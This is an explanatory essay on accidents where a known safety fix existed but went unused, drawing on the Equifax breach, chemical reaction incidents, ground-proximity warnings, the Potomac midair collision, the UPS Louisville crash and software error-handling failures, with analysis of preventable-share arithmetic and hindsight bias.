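# When known safety fixes existed but went unused before an accident

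## What does it mean to say a known fix went unused?

After a serious accident, investigators often find that somebody had already worked out how to prevent it. A better valve, a software update or a checklist had existed, sometimes for years, but the organisation was not using it. Engineers and sociologists have argued about such cases since at least the 1970s, at first in mines, railways and chemical plants and later in hospitals and computer networks. The same issue now arises for artificial intelligence, because researchers have published many methods for testing and restricting AI systems, but it is unclear how many developers use them.

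A known fix is a measure that, before the accident, someone had devised and described somewhere the operator could have found it. The operator is whoever runs the plant, ship, ward or network. The date matters most because almost any accident suggests a remedy once its causes are clear, and an operator cannot have neglected a remedy that nobody had thought of beforehand.

### The Equifax breach

The 2017 theft of personal records from Equifax fits the definition closely. Equifax is one of the three large American consumer reporting agencies, which compile people's credit histories and sell them to lenders. On 8 March 2017 the United States Computer Emergency Readiness Team, part of the Department of Homeland Security, warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a common open-source toolkit for building web applications. The flaw let an outsider run commands on an affected machine. A patch, or software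 update to remove the flaw, was available by that day, according to The NAFCU Journal (2018), a trade magazine for credit unions.

Equifax responded quickly at first. Its security team ordered staff to patch every vulnerable system within 48 hours, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), which later sued the company. Richard Smith, the former chief executive, told Congress that the internal notice went out on 9 March and that a scan for vulnerable machines ran on 15 March. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, that relies heavily on what Equifax officials told the auditors, explains why both failed. The recipient list was out of date, so the notice never reached the people responsible for patching the company's online dispute portal, a website where consumers challenge errors in their credit files. The scan then failed to detect the flaw on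 that portal.

Before the scan, on 10 March, unidentified people searching for the flaw found the portal, entered it and confirmed that they could run commands, but took nothing. On 13 May, in what Equifax officials described to GAO as a separate incident, attackers entered the portal and began taking data. They found a store of unencrypted usernames and passwords, spread from the portal's three databases to 48 unrelated ones and ran about 9,000 queries. Equifax noticed on 29 July, about 76 days later. GAO reported that at least 145.5 million people in the United States were affected, while the FTC reported about 147 million. The company agreed to pay at least $575 million.

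The official accounts give different reasons why the portal went unpatched. Smith blamed one individual for not passing on the instruction to patch it. GAO reported an outdated mailing list, and the FTC alleged that Equifax never checked whether employees had carried out the instruction. These accounts imply different remedies (a more careful employee, an up-to-date list, or a check that the work was done), but only the check would have caught both of the other failures.

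The House Oversight Committee, in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), published its Republican staff's finding that the breach was "entirely preventable". The FTC's chairman was more cautious, saying that basic steps "may have prevented" it. The dates largely support the staff's finding. The 48-hour deadline for patching, counted from 9 March, fell on 11 March, the day after the first intruders got in, so patching that day would have been too late to keep them out. But it would still have closed the portal two months before the theft on 13 May, unless someone had left a second way in during those first days.

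It is also uncertain whether fixing the known flaw would have prevented the Equifax breach. A federal grand jury later charged four members of the Chinese military with the hack, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Chinese military personnel charged with computer fraud, economic espionage and wire fraud*. Unlike a corroded pipe, a military unit that is blocked at one point may well try others, and a company with Equifax's weaknesses probably had other flaws it could exploit.

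### Seven stages at which a fix can be lost

Several steps separate a hazard from a working safeguard, and a fix can be lost at any of them. The table lists the steps, using the Struts patch as an example.

| Stage | How a fix is lost there | The Struts patch at Equifax |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is recognised | Nobody sees the danger, or people who hold parts of the evidence never compare them | Passed: public alert on 8 March |
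| A fix is devised | People know the danger and have no remedy | Passed: patch available by 8 March |
| The fix is shown to work | A remedy exists but the evidence for it is thin | Not in dispute |
| The operator hears of it | The news does not reach anyone who could act | Lost in part: the company had the alert, the portal's administrators did not |
| The operator accepts it and pays for it | Managers doubt the danger or refuse the cost | Passed: order to patch within 48 hours |
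| Staff install it | Managers approve the fix and nobody does the work | Lost: the portal stayed unpatched |
| It works on the day | The safeguard is in place but broken or switched off | Never reached |

Real cases do not always follow the table's order. At Equifax, the security team accepted the fix before the right administrators had heard of it, because in a large organisation the person who first receives the news must pass it on to others inside. "The operator knew" can therefore be true of the company even when nobody working on the machine knew.

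The patch was only one of several safeguards that might have stopped or reduced the theft. Equifax had bought a device to inspect network traffic for signs of attack, and it was in place throughout. But it could not read encrypted traffic because its digital certificate, a kind of electronic credential, had expired. GAO reported that the certificate expired about ten months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee gave 19 months, and added that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates lapse. When an administrator finally renewed the certificate, signs of the intrusion appeared at once. This safeguard had passed every stage except the last. GAO also reported that Equifax had no barriers between databases, kept passwords in plain text and did not limit the number of queries. Its report does not explain why those protections were missing, so we cannot tell from it whether Equifax had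 rejected, postponed or never considered them.

The stages also affect which accidents are counted. If nobody had recognised the hazard, or nobody had devised a remedy, there was no known fix and the accident does not belong in the tally. A fix without good evidence behind it is harder to classify, since an operator who declines it may be behaving sensibly. A safeguard that is present but broken can be counted either way. One analyst may treat Equifax's inspection device as a fix in use that failed, and another as a fix that was not really in use, so their totals will differ even though they agree on the facts.

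### The arithmetic of preventable accidents

Suppose investigators review all the accidents of some kind in a given year and conclude that a known fix would have prevented 64% of them. It doesn't follow that most operators ignored the fix, as a short calculation shows.

Adoption, u, is the fraction of operators who use the fix. Effectiveness, e, is the fraction of accidents it prevents where it is used. The preventable share is the fraction of actual accidents that would not have happened if every operator had used the fix. For now, we assume that all operators would face the same risk without it.

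If 1,000 plants each have a 10% chance of an accident in a year and none has the fix, there are 100 accidents. If 80% of them adopt a fix that is 90% effective, those 800 plants have 8 accidents instead of 80. The other 200 still have 20, for a total of 28. If every plant had used the fix, there would have been 10 accidents, so universal use would have prevented 18 of the 28, or 64%.

In general the number of accidents is proportional to 1 − ue, and under universal adoption it would be proportional to 1 − e. The difference between the two is (1 − u)e, and dividing it by the actual number gives

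preventable share = (1 − u)e / (1 − ue).

With e at 0.9 and adoption at only 20%, the same plants have 82 accidents, of which universal use would have prevented 72, or 88%. Raising adoption to 80% cuts accidents by about two-thirds, to 28, but lowers the preventable share only to 64%. Plants that use a good fix rarely appear in the accident records, so most of the plants that do appear lack it. At 95% adoption, the share is still 31%.

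An industry can therefore have a high preventable share even when it has done most of what it should. The share is also a poor guide to how good the fix is. It would be 47% if one in ten operators used a mediocre fix (e = 0.5), and also if nine in ten used an excellent one (e = 0.9). Telling these situations apart requires measuring adoption among operators who had no accident, and accident investigators seldom have reason to visit them.

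A common mistake is to note only whether the fix was present and count every accident without it as preventable. In the example with 80% adoption, 20 of the 28 accidents, or 71%, happened at plants without the fix. That figure overstates the preventable share, because the fix would have failed in a tenth of those 20 cases. The overstatement is small for a very effective fix, but one that works half the time would have prevented only half of the accidents in which it was absent.

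The assumption of equal risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Operators who skip one safeguard may be careless in other ways. If plants without the fix have twice the underlying risk of the others, the preventable share at 80% adoption rises from 64% to 75%, though the fix might work less well at carelessly run plants. Conversely, operators with the most dangerous processes may adopt the fix first. If plants without it have half the underlying risk of the others, the share falls to 50%.

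### Hindsight

The arithmetic so far depends on investigators being able to tell whether a fix would have prevented an accident and whether the operator could have known to use it. They make both judgements after the accident, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once its outcome is known.

The classic experiment is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to do well. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew the mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. One group of students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four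 other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. The added sentence was false for three of these groups.

English-speaking students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. A false ending had a similar effect. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with a riot in Atlanta and two psychiatric cases as the other stories, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. A report that something had happened roughly doubled its perceived odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed improbable.

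Some of this could be reasonable, because a reader who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about Gurkhas. So Fischhoff asked another group of students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They could not fully do it, and overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people also overestimated what others had known, which is the error to worry about when an inquiry judges a plant manager.

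Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this detail's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. The memo at the centre of an inquiry's report may have seemed about as important as many other papers on the day it arrived. Fischhoff quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who had studied the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In a later essay, *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff credited her study with showing how observers came to blame the naval commander for missing signals that had been "buried in noise".

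The effect Fischhoff found is probably real, but its size is uncertain. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, finding a medium-sized effect with 890 participants. The other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, failed, but their titles are so alike that they may well describe a single study. Even Fischhoff's figures imply only a moderate distortion. If doubled odds are the right measure, an event that deserved a probability of 10% beforehand would seem to deserve about 18% afterwards. That is enough to change a close verdict on whether a manager should have acted. But if there was a documented alert with a patch attached and an internal order to install it, the distortion could not by itself make a failure to install the patch look negligent if it was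 not.

### Investigations that begin with the accident

A second distortion would remain even if investigators had perfect judgement, because they start from accidents. They never see cases in which a fix worked or in which no accident followed a warning.

If engineers at each of 1,000 plants wrote one memo a year predicting a disaster, and five disasters followed, every inquiry would find a memo. That would look damning, even though each memo had only a 1 in 200 chance of being right. Whether a manager should have acted on a memo depends on that probability and on the cost of acting, and the accident file contains neither.

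Missing safeguards raise the same difficulty. Suppose there are ten known fixes for a type of hazard, each used at 80% of plants, and that plants adopt each fix independently of the others. Then 89% of plants lack at least one. An investigator who checks the list after an accident will nearly always find a gap, but the same is true at plants that had no accident. "A known fix was missing" is thus a much weaker finding than "this fix was missing and would have prevented the accident". The finding about the patch at Equifax is of the stronger kind, because the attackers got in through the flaw that the patch removed. The finding about the missing limit on database queries is weaker, because a limit might have slowed the theft or drawn attention to it, but nobody can be sure.

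GAO examined only Equifax, so its report doesn't count the companies that left Struts unpatched that spring and lost nothing, or those that avoided a breach by patching in time. Statistics on break-ins through unpatched software have the same gap unless someone also counts the unpatched machines that nobody attacked. In medicine, a partial check is possible because several doctors can review the same hospital record independently, and they disagree a good deal about which harms were preventable.

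Better evidence comes from comparing operators with and without a fix, including those that had no accidents, or from tracking accident rates as a fix spreads. Where only accident reports exist, an investigator can still insist on dated documents. A bulletin from the year before the accident is much stronger evidence that the fix was known than an expert's later opinion that everybody in the trade knew.

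### Unassembled information, unused knowledge and normal accidents

Three writers have shaped how people in the field explain unused fixes, and they disagree about how far better use of knowledge could go.

In a 1976 article and the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner used official inquiry reports to study disasters, including the slide of a colliery tip onto the village of Aberfan in 1966, the collision of a train with a heavy transporter on a level crossing at Hixon in 1968, and the fire at the Summerland leisure centre in 1973. Turner found that disasters typically had a long "incubation period", in which signs of danger accumulated but did not change what people believed about the hazard. Different people and organisations held different parts of the information, and nobody put them together. At Hixon, a rule required drivers of very slow loads to telephone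 the signalman before crossing, but neither the transporter's crew nor its police escort did so.

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who wrote widely on process safety, blamed accidents on a "failure to use the knowledge we have", according to *Learning lessons from major incidents* (2022), a collection of 52 one-page case summaries from the Institution of Chemical Engineers. *Accident Investigation*, a chapter of the book *What Went Wrong?*, argues that almost none of the accidents in the book needed to happen, because similar ones had happened before, accounts of them had been published, and someone knew how to prevent them even if the people on the job did not. Kletz put much of this down to forgetting: "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memory, and they move on."

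Turner and Kletz describe different failures that need different remedies, though they are often taken to be making the same point. In Turner's cases, no single person may have had all the relevant knowledge, so the hazard went unrecognised until after the accident. The remedy is to bring people with partial knowledge into contact. In Kletz's cases, the full knowledge was already in the library, and the remedy is to get it to the people who need it and preserve it among them when staff leave. Equifax had both problems to some extent. The security team knew about the flaw in Struts but evidently did not know that the dispute portal was still exposed to it.

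Kletz's "almost all" deserves some caution because it describes the accidents in a book written to teach engineers, and an author with that purpose will naturally favour accidents with a clear lesson. IChemE's collection has the same slant. In an introductory piece, process safety specialist Andy Rushton writes that most incidents prove to be "recognisable near relations" of earlier ones, but such resemblances are easy to find with hindsight. The claim that someone, somewhere, knew the answer is also a weak one, since an account in a specialist journal may be public without being anywhere the staff of a small plant would look.

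The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that knowledge is what limits safety. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some accidents are built into systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In such systems, small faults will occasionally combine in ways no one foresaw, and no list of fixes can cover every combination. Safety devices can add to the problem, because each is another component that can fail, interact with the rest or mislead operators.

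Equifax's inspection device is a modest example of that last point. It depended on a certificate that somebody had to remember to renew, and once the certificate expired, the device inspected none of the encrypted traffic. Otherwise, the breach fits Perrow's theory poorly, because its main cause was simple and the company had two months to correct it.

The calculation can be adjusted for Perrow's objection. Suppose a fix prevents 90% of the old accidents but causes new ones equal to 10% of the old total. Its net effectiveness is then 80%, and at 80% adoption the preventable share is 44%, compared with 64% in the simple calculation. If the side effects are large enough, universal adoption would increase accidents. An inquiry into one accident cannot detect this, because it covers only an accident the fix would have prevented and not those the fix might have caused elsewhere.

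The dispute between Kletz and Perrow is partly about what counts as knowing. Once a strange chain of faults is known, an engineer can nearly always name a cheap device that would have interrupted it. Kletz would look for an earlier accident of the same type and often find one. Perrow would reply that before the event this chain was one of thousands that were possible, and that nobody could have guarded against them all. In many cases, dated records can show whether anyone had described the measure before the accident, but judging whether it was worth having requires comparing the total number of accidents, of every kind, among operators who had installed it and operators who had not.

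## How often did a known fix exist in industrial and transport accidents?

Very few researchers have checked each accident in a large set to see whether a fix already existed. The closest work in industry and transport is a count of chemical accidents and a study of aircraft flown into the ground, but neither quite measures the share of accidents that were preventable. Investigations of single crashes can establish much more about what people knew beforehand, but they can't show how often known fixes went unused.

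### Chemical reactions out of control

The chemical count comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. After a runaway reaction injured nine workers at a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, in 1998, the board decided to look for similar accidents. For *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), its staff searched more than 40 sources, including regulators' databases, technical journals and news reports. They found 167 uncontrolled reactions at American industrial sites between January 1980 and June 2001 that had killed or injured people, forced an evacuation or done serious damage. Forty-eight of these were fatal, killing 108 people in total.

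In over 90% of the 167 incidents, chemists had already described the hazard in literature available to the industry. A company could have looked it up in *Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards*, for example, or used a program from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that predicts which chemicals are dangerous to mix.

Some accidents involved very ordinary chemistry. In June 1999 a truck driver arrived at night at Whitehall Leather in Michigan with a load of sodium hydrosulfide. The only chemical the supervisor had ever received on that shift was ferrous sulfate, which staff called "pickle acid", so he sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals reacted to produce hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, which killed the driver.

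Companies made little use of the computer tools. Of nine that answered a CSB survey, five considered such tools "not valuable" and only two used the NOAA program. CSB did not ask whether the companies had tried the tools before judging them, so it is unclear whether their opinions came from experience.

### What the 90% measures

The board published its underlying records a year later. CSB's *Incident Data* (2003) records whether knowledge of the reaction in each accident was available in open literature, but does not specify when that knowledge became available. The staff reviewed accidents since 1980 in the early 2000s, so a reaction that chemists first described after an explosion in 1985 could have counted as documented.

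In February 1999, an explosion killed five people at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania, where the company was distilling hydroxylamine. The last reading before the explosion put the solution at 86%. The research that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) cites for explosions at about that concentration appeared in 2001, after the accident. The date makes little difference in this case, because hydroxylamine was already on a federal list of highly hazardous chemicals, but it might matter in more obscure cases.

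CSB also could not determine the type of reaction in 23% of the incidents, or about 38 of them. For known chemistry to account for more than 90% of the 167 incidents, the staff must have classed at least 22 of those 38 as known. This is possible because an accident report might name the two chemicals that mixed without explaining how they reacted, but there must be little evidence for such entries.

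A more serious problem is that a hazard can be documented without a fix being available. CSB judged the guidance on managing reactive hazards "neither complete nor sufficiently explicit". Chemists could find a good deal on identifying dangerous reactions during research and design, but much less on working out the worst case, using test results in a plant's hazard review, or keeping incompatible chemicals apart at a firm that only stores them. The supervisor at Whitehall needed that last kind of guidance. A table of incompatible chemicals would not have helped, because the supervisor believed the truck was carrying pickle acid. A rule requiring someone to check the delivery papers before connecting the hose would probably have saved the driver. It is hard to believe that nobody in the trade had thought of such a rule, but the 90% figure is not evidence either way.

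Information on causes might have filled this gap, but the board had it for only 37 of the 167 incidents. It recorded inadequate procedures for storing or handling chemicals in 17 of them, and an inadequate evaluation of the hazard in 16. Just one involved a previously unknown reactive hazard. That fits with the 90%, but with so few incidents, the true share of unknown hazards could be as high as 14% even if the 37 were a random sample. They probably were not, because investigators tend to write up the worst accidents. "Inadequate" is also a judgement made after the incident, so hindsight may have biased it.

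Some accident records still contain little detail about causes. Wood (2018), in *Analysing Accidents and Lessons Learned*, reviewed reports on 108 European chemical accidents and near misses from 2011 to 2017. In 42% of them, the lessons concerned only technical matters, such as failed equipment, and only 17% included lessons about how the company was organised.

Others restated the board's finding as a stronger claim. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, summarised the study on a slide in *CSB Study & Report*, where a documented hazard became "the information necessary to have prevented the incident". Nobody had tested that claim. Estimating the share of accidents that were preventable also requires knowing how often somebody had described a workable safeguard, how often the site lacked it, and how often it would have worked. If those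 figures were 80%, 90% and 80%, a 90% rate of documented hazards would give a preventable share of only 52%. The three figures are invented, but not outlandish.

The 90% figure does support the narrower conclusion that chemical accidents from reactions unknown to science were rare. This is useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a literature search.

The board also proposed remedies of its own, which went largely unused for a long time. OSHA's process safety standard, the main federal rule for plants with highly hazardous chemicals, covered only 38 chemicals for their reactivity. More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals covered by neither that standard nor the equivalent Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule. In 1997, the two agencies' joint investigators had already recommended that the agencies consider listing more reactive chemicals, in a report on an explosion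 that killed five people at Napp Technologies in New Jersey.

In September 2002 the CSB approved 18 recommendations. It asked OSHA and the EPA to extend their rules to reactive hazards, including those from combinations of chemicals, and asked OSHA to keep records that could be used to track reactive accidents. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, OSHA declined the record-keeping request in November 2003, began collecting such data in 2014, and satisfied the board in October 2021. OSHA was still evaluating how its standard should deal with reactive hazards at that point, 19 years after the study.

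### Aircraft flown into the ground

Aviation had a more definite fix, a single device called the ground-proximity warning system (GPWS). It sounds an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously near the ground or closing on it too fast. This addresses controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies an aircraft they can control into the ground or water without realising the danger. Some airlines began installing GPWS voluntarily in the early 1970s. In 1972 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, recommended making it compulsory for US airlines. An international standard that took effect in 1978 required it on new large aircraft flying between countries.

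In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many aircraft were still flying into the ground without a ground proximity warning system (GPWS). *An Analysis of Controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) Accidents* (Khatwa and Roelen, Flight Safety Foundation, 1996) covers 156 fatal CFIT accidents from 1988 to 1994, in which 3,177 people died. Of the 108 aircraft whose equipment could be established, 81 (75%) had no GPWS. The share across all 156 accidents could be anywhere from 52%, if all of the other 48 aircraft had the device, to 83%, if none did.

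The remaining 27 aircraft had GPWS. The alarm sounded in 15 of these accidents and did not sound in nine; whether it sounded in the other three is unknown. At least 21 of the 27 aircraft carried early versions of GPWS. Khatwa and Roelen could determine the crew's response in only 12 cases, and in eight of those the crew did not react.

The preventable-share formula requires knowing how many flights had the device, including those that landed safely. Khatwa and Roelen had hoped to compare accident flights with ordinary ones but could not get most of the data, so their study contains no accident rates with and without GPWS. We can still calculate a range of estimates, because the preventable share also equals the share of crashed aircraft without the device multiplied by the device's effectiveness. Among the 108 accidents with known equipment, 75% of the aircraft lacked GPWS, so the preventable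 share would be 38% if the device stops half of such accidents and 68% if it stops nine in ten, and it can't be more than 75%.

The 75% figure alone does not show that GPWS works. The table shows how effective GPWS would have to be to produce that figure at different levels of adoption, assuming that aircraft with and without it otherwise face equal risk.

| Flights with GPWS | Effectiveness that would leave 75% of crashed aircraft without it | Preventable share |
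|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 70% | 86% | 64% |
| 90% | 96% | 72% |

If only a quarter of flights had carried GPWS, a completely useless device would have produced the same statistic.

The assumption of equal risk is also badly wrong here. At least 22 of the 27 aircraft with GPWS belonged to major airlines, and none belonged to an air taxi company. Air taxis mostly flew with a single pilot, often in small piston-engined aircraft. GPWS was a known fix, but about 40% of the aircraft in the sample were so light that even the wider international rules planned for the end of 1998 would not have required it.

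It is also hard to isolate the effect of GPWS by comparing groups of flights. Among scheduled flights of major airlines, Khatwa and Roelen found 3.8 times as many terrain accidents per flight on international routes, where the international GPWS standard applied, as on domestic ones, where it did not. This doesn't show that GPWS causes accidents, because some countries, including the United States, required it on domestic flights too, and international crews presumably flew more often to unfamiliar airports. By region, the rate was zero in North America and the Middle East and 0.70 per million flights in Africa. This difference may not be due to GPWS, since North American airports also tended to have better radar and landing aids.

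Terrain accidents became less frequent after GPWS arrived, but radar coverage, crew training and approach procedures were improving over the same period. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, suggested that the improvement was not worldwide because some states did not comply with the international standard. There is more direct evidence for a later, enhanced version. Don Bateman, chief engineer at its manufacturer, Honeywell, told FlightGlobal of more than 30 incidents in which it had given crews timely warning. However, the count came from the manufacturer, and some of those crews might have noticed the ground anyway. The device probably prevented many accidents where airlines fitted it, but these sources don't show what fraction.

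### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided less than 300 feet above the Potomac River, as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the accident "100% preventable", AVweb reported. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), dates enough of the earlier events to show which preventive measures existed before the collision.

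One such fix was a cockpit display of nearby traffic. Aircraft using a system called ADS-B broadcast their positions (ADS-B Out), and those with a receiver (ADS-B In) can display the others and warn pilots about them. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed to require the transmitters but not the receivers. The National Transportation Safety Board objected in February 2008, writing that receivers would make "an immediate and substantial contribution to safety", especially near airports. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to begin writing a rule that would require receivers in the busiest airspace. Congress repealed that instruction in 2018, before the FAA had issued a rule.

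The NTSB tried again in 2021, after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska. It recommended traffic displays with audible alerts for air tours and for charter and commuter operators. The FAA replied in 2023 that its existing requirements were adequate, and repeated this on 6 November 2024, twelve weeks before the Washington collision. These later recommendations would not have covered the jet, because it was on a scheduled airline flight. The board's 2008 letter bears most directly on the accident.

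On the night of the collision, the jet had only an older collision-warning system. It announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact but did not indicate where the traffic was. The system can also issue instructions to climb or descend, but its designers had disabled that function below 900 feet during descent to avoid false alarms. In an NTSB simulation, a system using ADS-B gave the jet's crew the helicopter's direction and distance 59 seconds and 35 seconds before the collision. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have alerted them 48 seconds before impact, but their helmets could not relay the sound, and they were probably not looking at the screens, which were strapped to their thighs.

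An extra 40 seconds would probably have been enough, but the jet's crew were busy with a difficult turn towards the runway and would still have had to find the helicopter against the city lights. The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position because its transponder was set up incorrectly, and the NTSB notes that these systems work best when every aircraft transmits.

The FAA's failure to act on the board's advice about receivers was classed by the board as a contributing factor. The board's finding of probable cause starts with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, followed by the agency's failure to review such routes or act on recommendations about the collision risk, and the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. The causes also include the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, an overloaded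 control tower, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

A change to the route would have needed no new equipment. Between January 2018 and February 2025, aircraft tracking data recorded 348 occasions when a helicopter on one of two routes past the airport came within 500 feet of an airplane. The FAA removed the stretch of route involved in the accident from its charts about six weeks after the collision.

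Some of the measures the board now recommends were not known fixes in January 2025. In one simulation, a newer collision-avoidance system cut the risk by more than 90%, but only after engineers had changed it to give instructions at lower altitudes. No aircraft had that modification, and the FAA has not yet established that it would be safe. A version for helicopters was still in development. Counting every useful device on the board's list as a known fix would overstate what the FAA and the Army had neglected.

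### The engine mount at Louisville

The evidence on the crash of UPS flight 2976 is still preliminary. During takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025, the MD-11 freighter lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing. The crash killed the three crew and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died weeks later. The NTSB had not yet stated a cause when it held a hearing in May 2026, according to OPB's *NTSB hearing will probe cause of fiery UPS jet crash* (2026).

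NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, issued in January 2026, describes the laboratory examination of a broken bearing from the rear mount between the pylon and the wing. The bearing's outer ring, called the race, had split in two. Fatigue cracks, which grow gradually under repeated loads, had started all the way round a groove on the race's inner surface and made up about 75% of the fracture.

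Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's original manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, wrote to operators on 7 February 2011 about four earlier failures of this type of bearing on three aircraft. Each failure had started at the same groove, and Boeing described a redesigned bearing without the groove. But it had concluded that a failure would not create a "safety of flight condition". It recommended fitting the new bearing only when an old one was no longer serviceable, and even then it did not prohibit fitting another of the old type.

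Boeing also added a check to the maintenance manual. During inspections normally done every 60 months, mechanics were to look for a race sticking out of its housing. In the earlier cases, the race had stuck out only after it had broken all the way through, so the check might well have missed a crack that was still growing.

There may have been earlier warnings. Cargo Facts reported from the May hearing that Boeing first sent a letter on the subject in 2008 and added the new bearing in the 2011 revision. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said that McDonnell Douglas had issued a bulletin in 1980 that did call failures of the bearing race a safety-of-flight condition. If he is right, the manufacturer came to see the danger as less serious over the next three decades.

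A better bearing was available more than 14 years before the crash. Whether it would have prevented the crash depends on which fractured first, the bearing or the metal lugs that held it, and the January update does not establish this. Investigators were still examining how UPS had applied Boeing's letter to its own maintenance.

UPS may have had little reason to hurry. In its 2011 letter, Boeing, the company best placed to know, told airlines that a better part was available and that the old one was not dangerous. That judgement may not have looked careless at the time, since operators had discovered the four earlier failures by noticing displaced pieces, not by losing an engine. In the table of stages above, this fix seems to have been lost when the manufacturer assessed the hazard, before any airline had to decide whether to pay for it.

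### Why the figures cannot be averaged

A known fix existed in 75% of the terrain accidents with known equipment and in over 90% of the chemical accidents. The terrain figure could be as low as 52% if the missing data all fell one way. Neither figure is the share of accidents that the fix would have prevented. For the terrain accidents with known equipment, that share is below 75%, and how far below depends on how well GPWS worked. For the chemical accidents there is no good estimate, and the records are as compatible with a share near 50% as with one near 90%.

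The two figures average about 83%, but that average is meaningless because they measure different things. One is the proportion of accidents in which chemists had described the hazard, and the other is the proportion in which an aircraft lacked a particular device. The samples also differ. The CSB looked only at American sites and included accidents that hurt nobody but forced an evacuation. Khatwa and Roelen included only fatal accidents and looked worldwide, although American accidents are overrepresented in their sample because the records were easier to get.

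The Washington and Louisville crashes can't simply be added to the tally either, because crashes picked for their long paper trails will naturally turn out to have had earlier warnings. The NTSB's list of 154 train accidents that automatic train control could have prevented can't be turned into a percentage on its own, because it leaves out the accidents that train control could not have prevented.

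## How often did a known fix exist in software failures and break-ins?

Software failures are easier to reconstruct than chemical accidents because researchers can often read the faulty code and make it fail again. They can then judge whether an ordinary test would have caught each fault. Break-ins are harder to judge because an attacker blocked by a fix might have found another way in, and many victims reveal little about what happened.

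### Failures without an attacker

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 failures in five widely used distributed systems, which store or process data across many machines and are meant to keep running when one breaks. The researchers chose the failures at random from serious faults that users had reported since 2010. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

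In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the program detected an initial error that it could have survived, but the code meant to handle that error did the wrong thing. Mishandled errors contributed to only 25% of the less serious failures.

Some handlers did nothing at all. Yuan and colleagues found this one in HDFS, a system for storing files across many machines:

```
try {
    journal.recoverSegments();
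} catch (IOException ex) {
}
```

The second line tries to recover users' data from a log of recent changes. If that fails, the program jumps to the last pair of braces, which contains no instructions. It then carries on as if the recovery had worked, and users can lose data without warning.

The researchers wrote a checker called Aspirator, which scans a program without running it and flags three kinds of error handler: those that are empty or only log a message, those that shut down the whole system in response to an overly broad category of errors, and those containing a programmer's note such as "TODO". Because of one unfinished handler of the last kind, a user had to log in to 4,000 machines to stop programs that had hung.

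| What went wrong | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error | 25% | A check like Aspirator |
| The handler shut everything down unnecessarily | 8% | A check like Aspirator |
| The programmer had left the handler unfinished | 2% | A check like Aspirator |
| The handler failed whenever it ran | 23% | Any test that made it run |
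| The handler did not allow for an unusual situation | 34% | No simple method |
| Error handling was not at fault | 8% | Not applicable |

The first four rows add up to 58%, the share of failures that Yuan and colleagues considered detectable by simple testing. This is closer to a preventable share than the chemical or aviation figure, because they judged whether a particular method would have caught each fault. But the sample is small, with only 48 failures, 21 of them from one system, HBase. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%.

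Such tests also seem "simple" partly because of hindsight. An engineer can easily write a test for a broken error handler after it has caused a failure, but a tester working beforehand would have had to force every handler to run. HDFS alone had 2,652 error handlers, and some ran only after a rare sequence of events.

The researchers derived Aspirator's rules from these same failures, so the tool was not a known fix. Unsurprisingly, then, it would have caught the faults behind a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems it could analyze. But the advice behind it, not to ignore errors, was much older.

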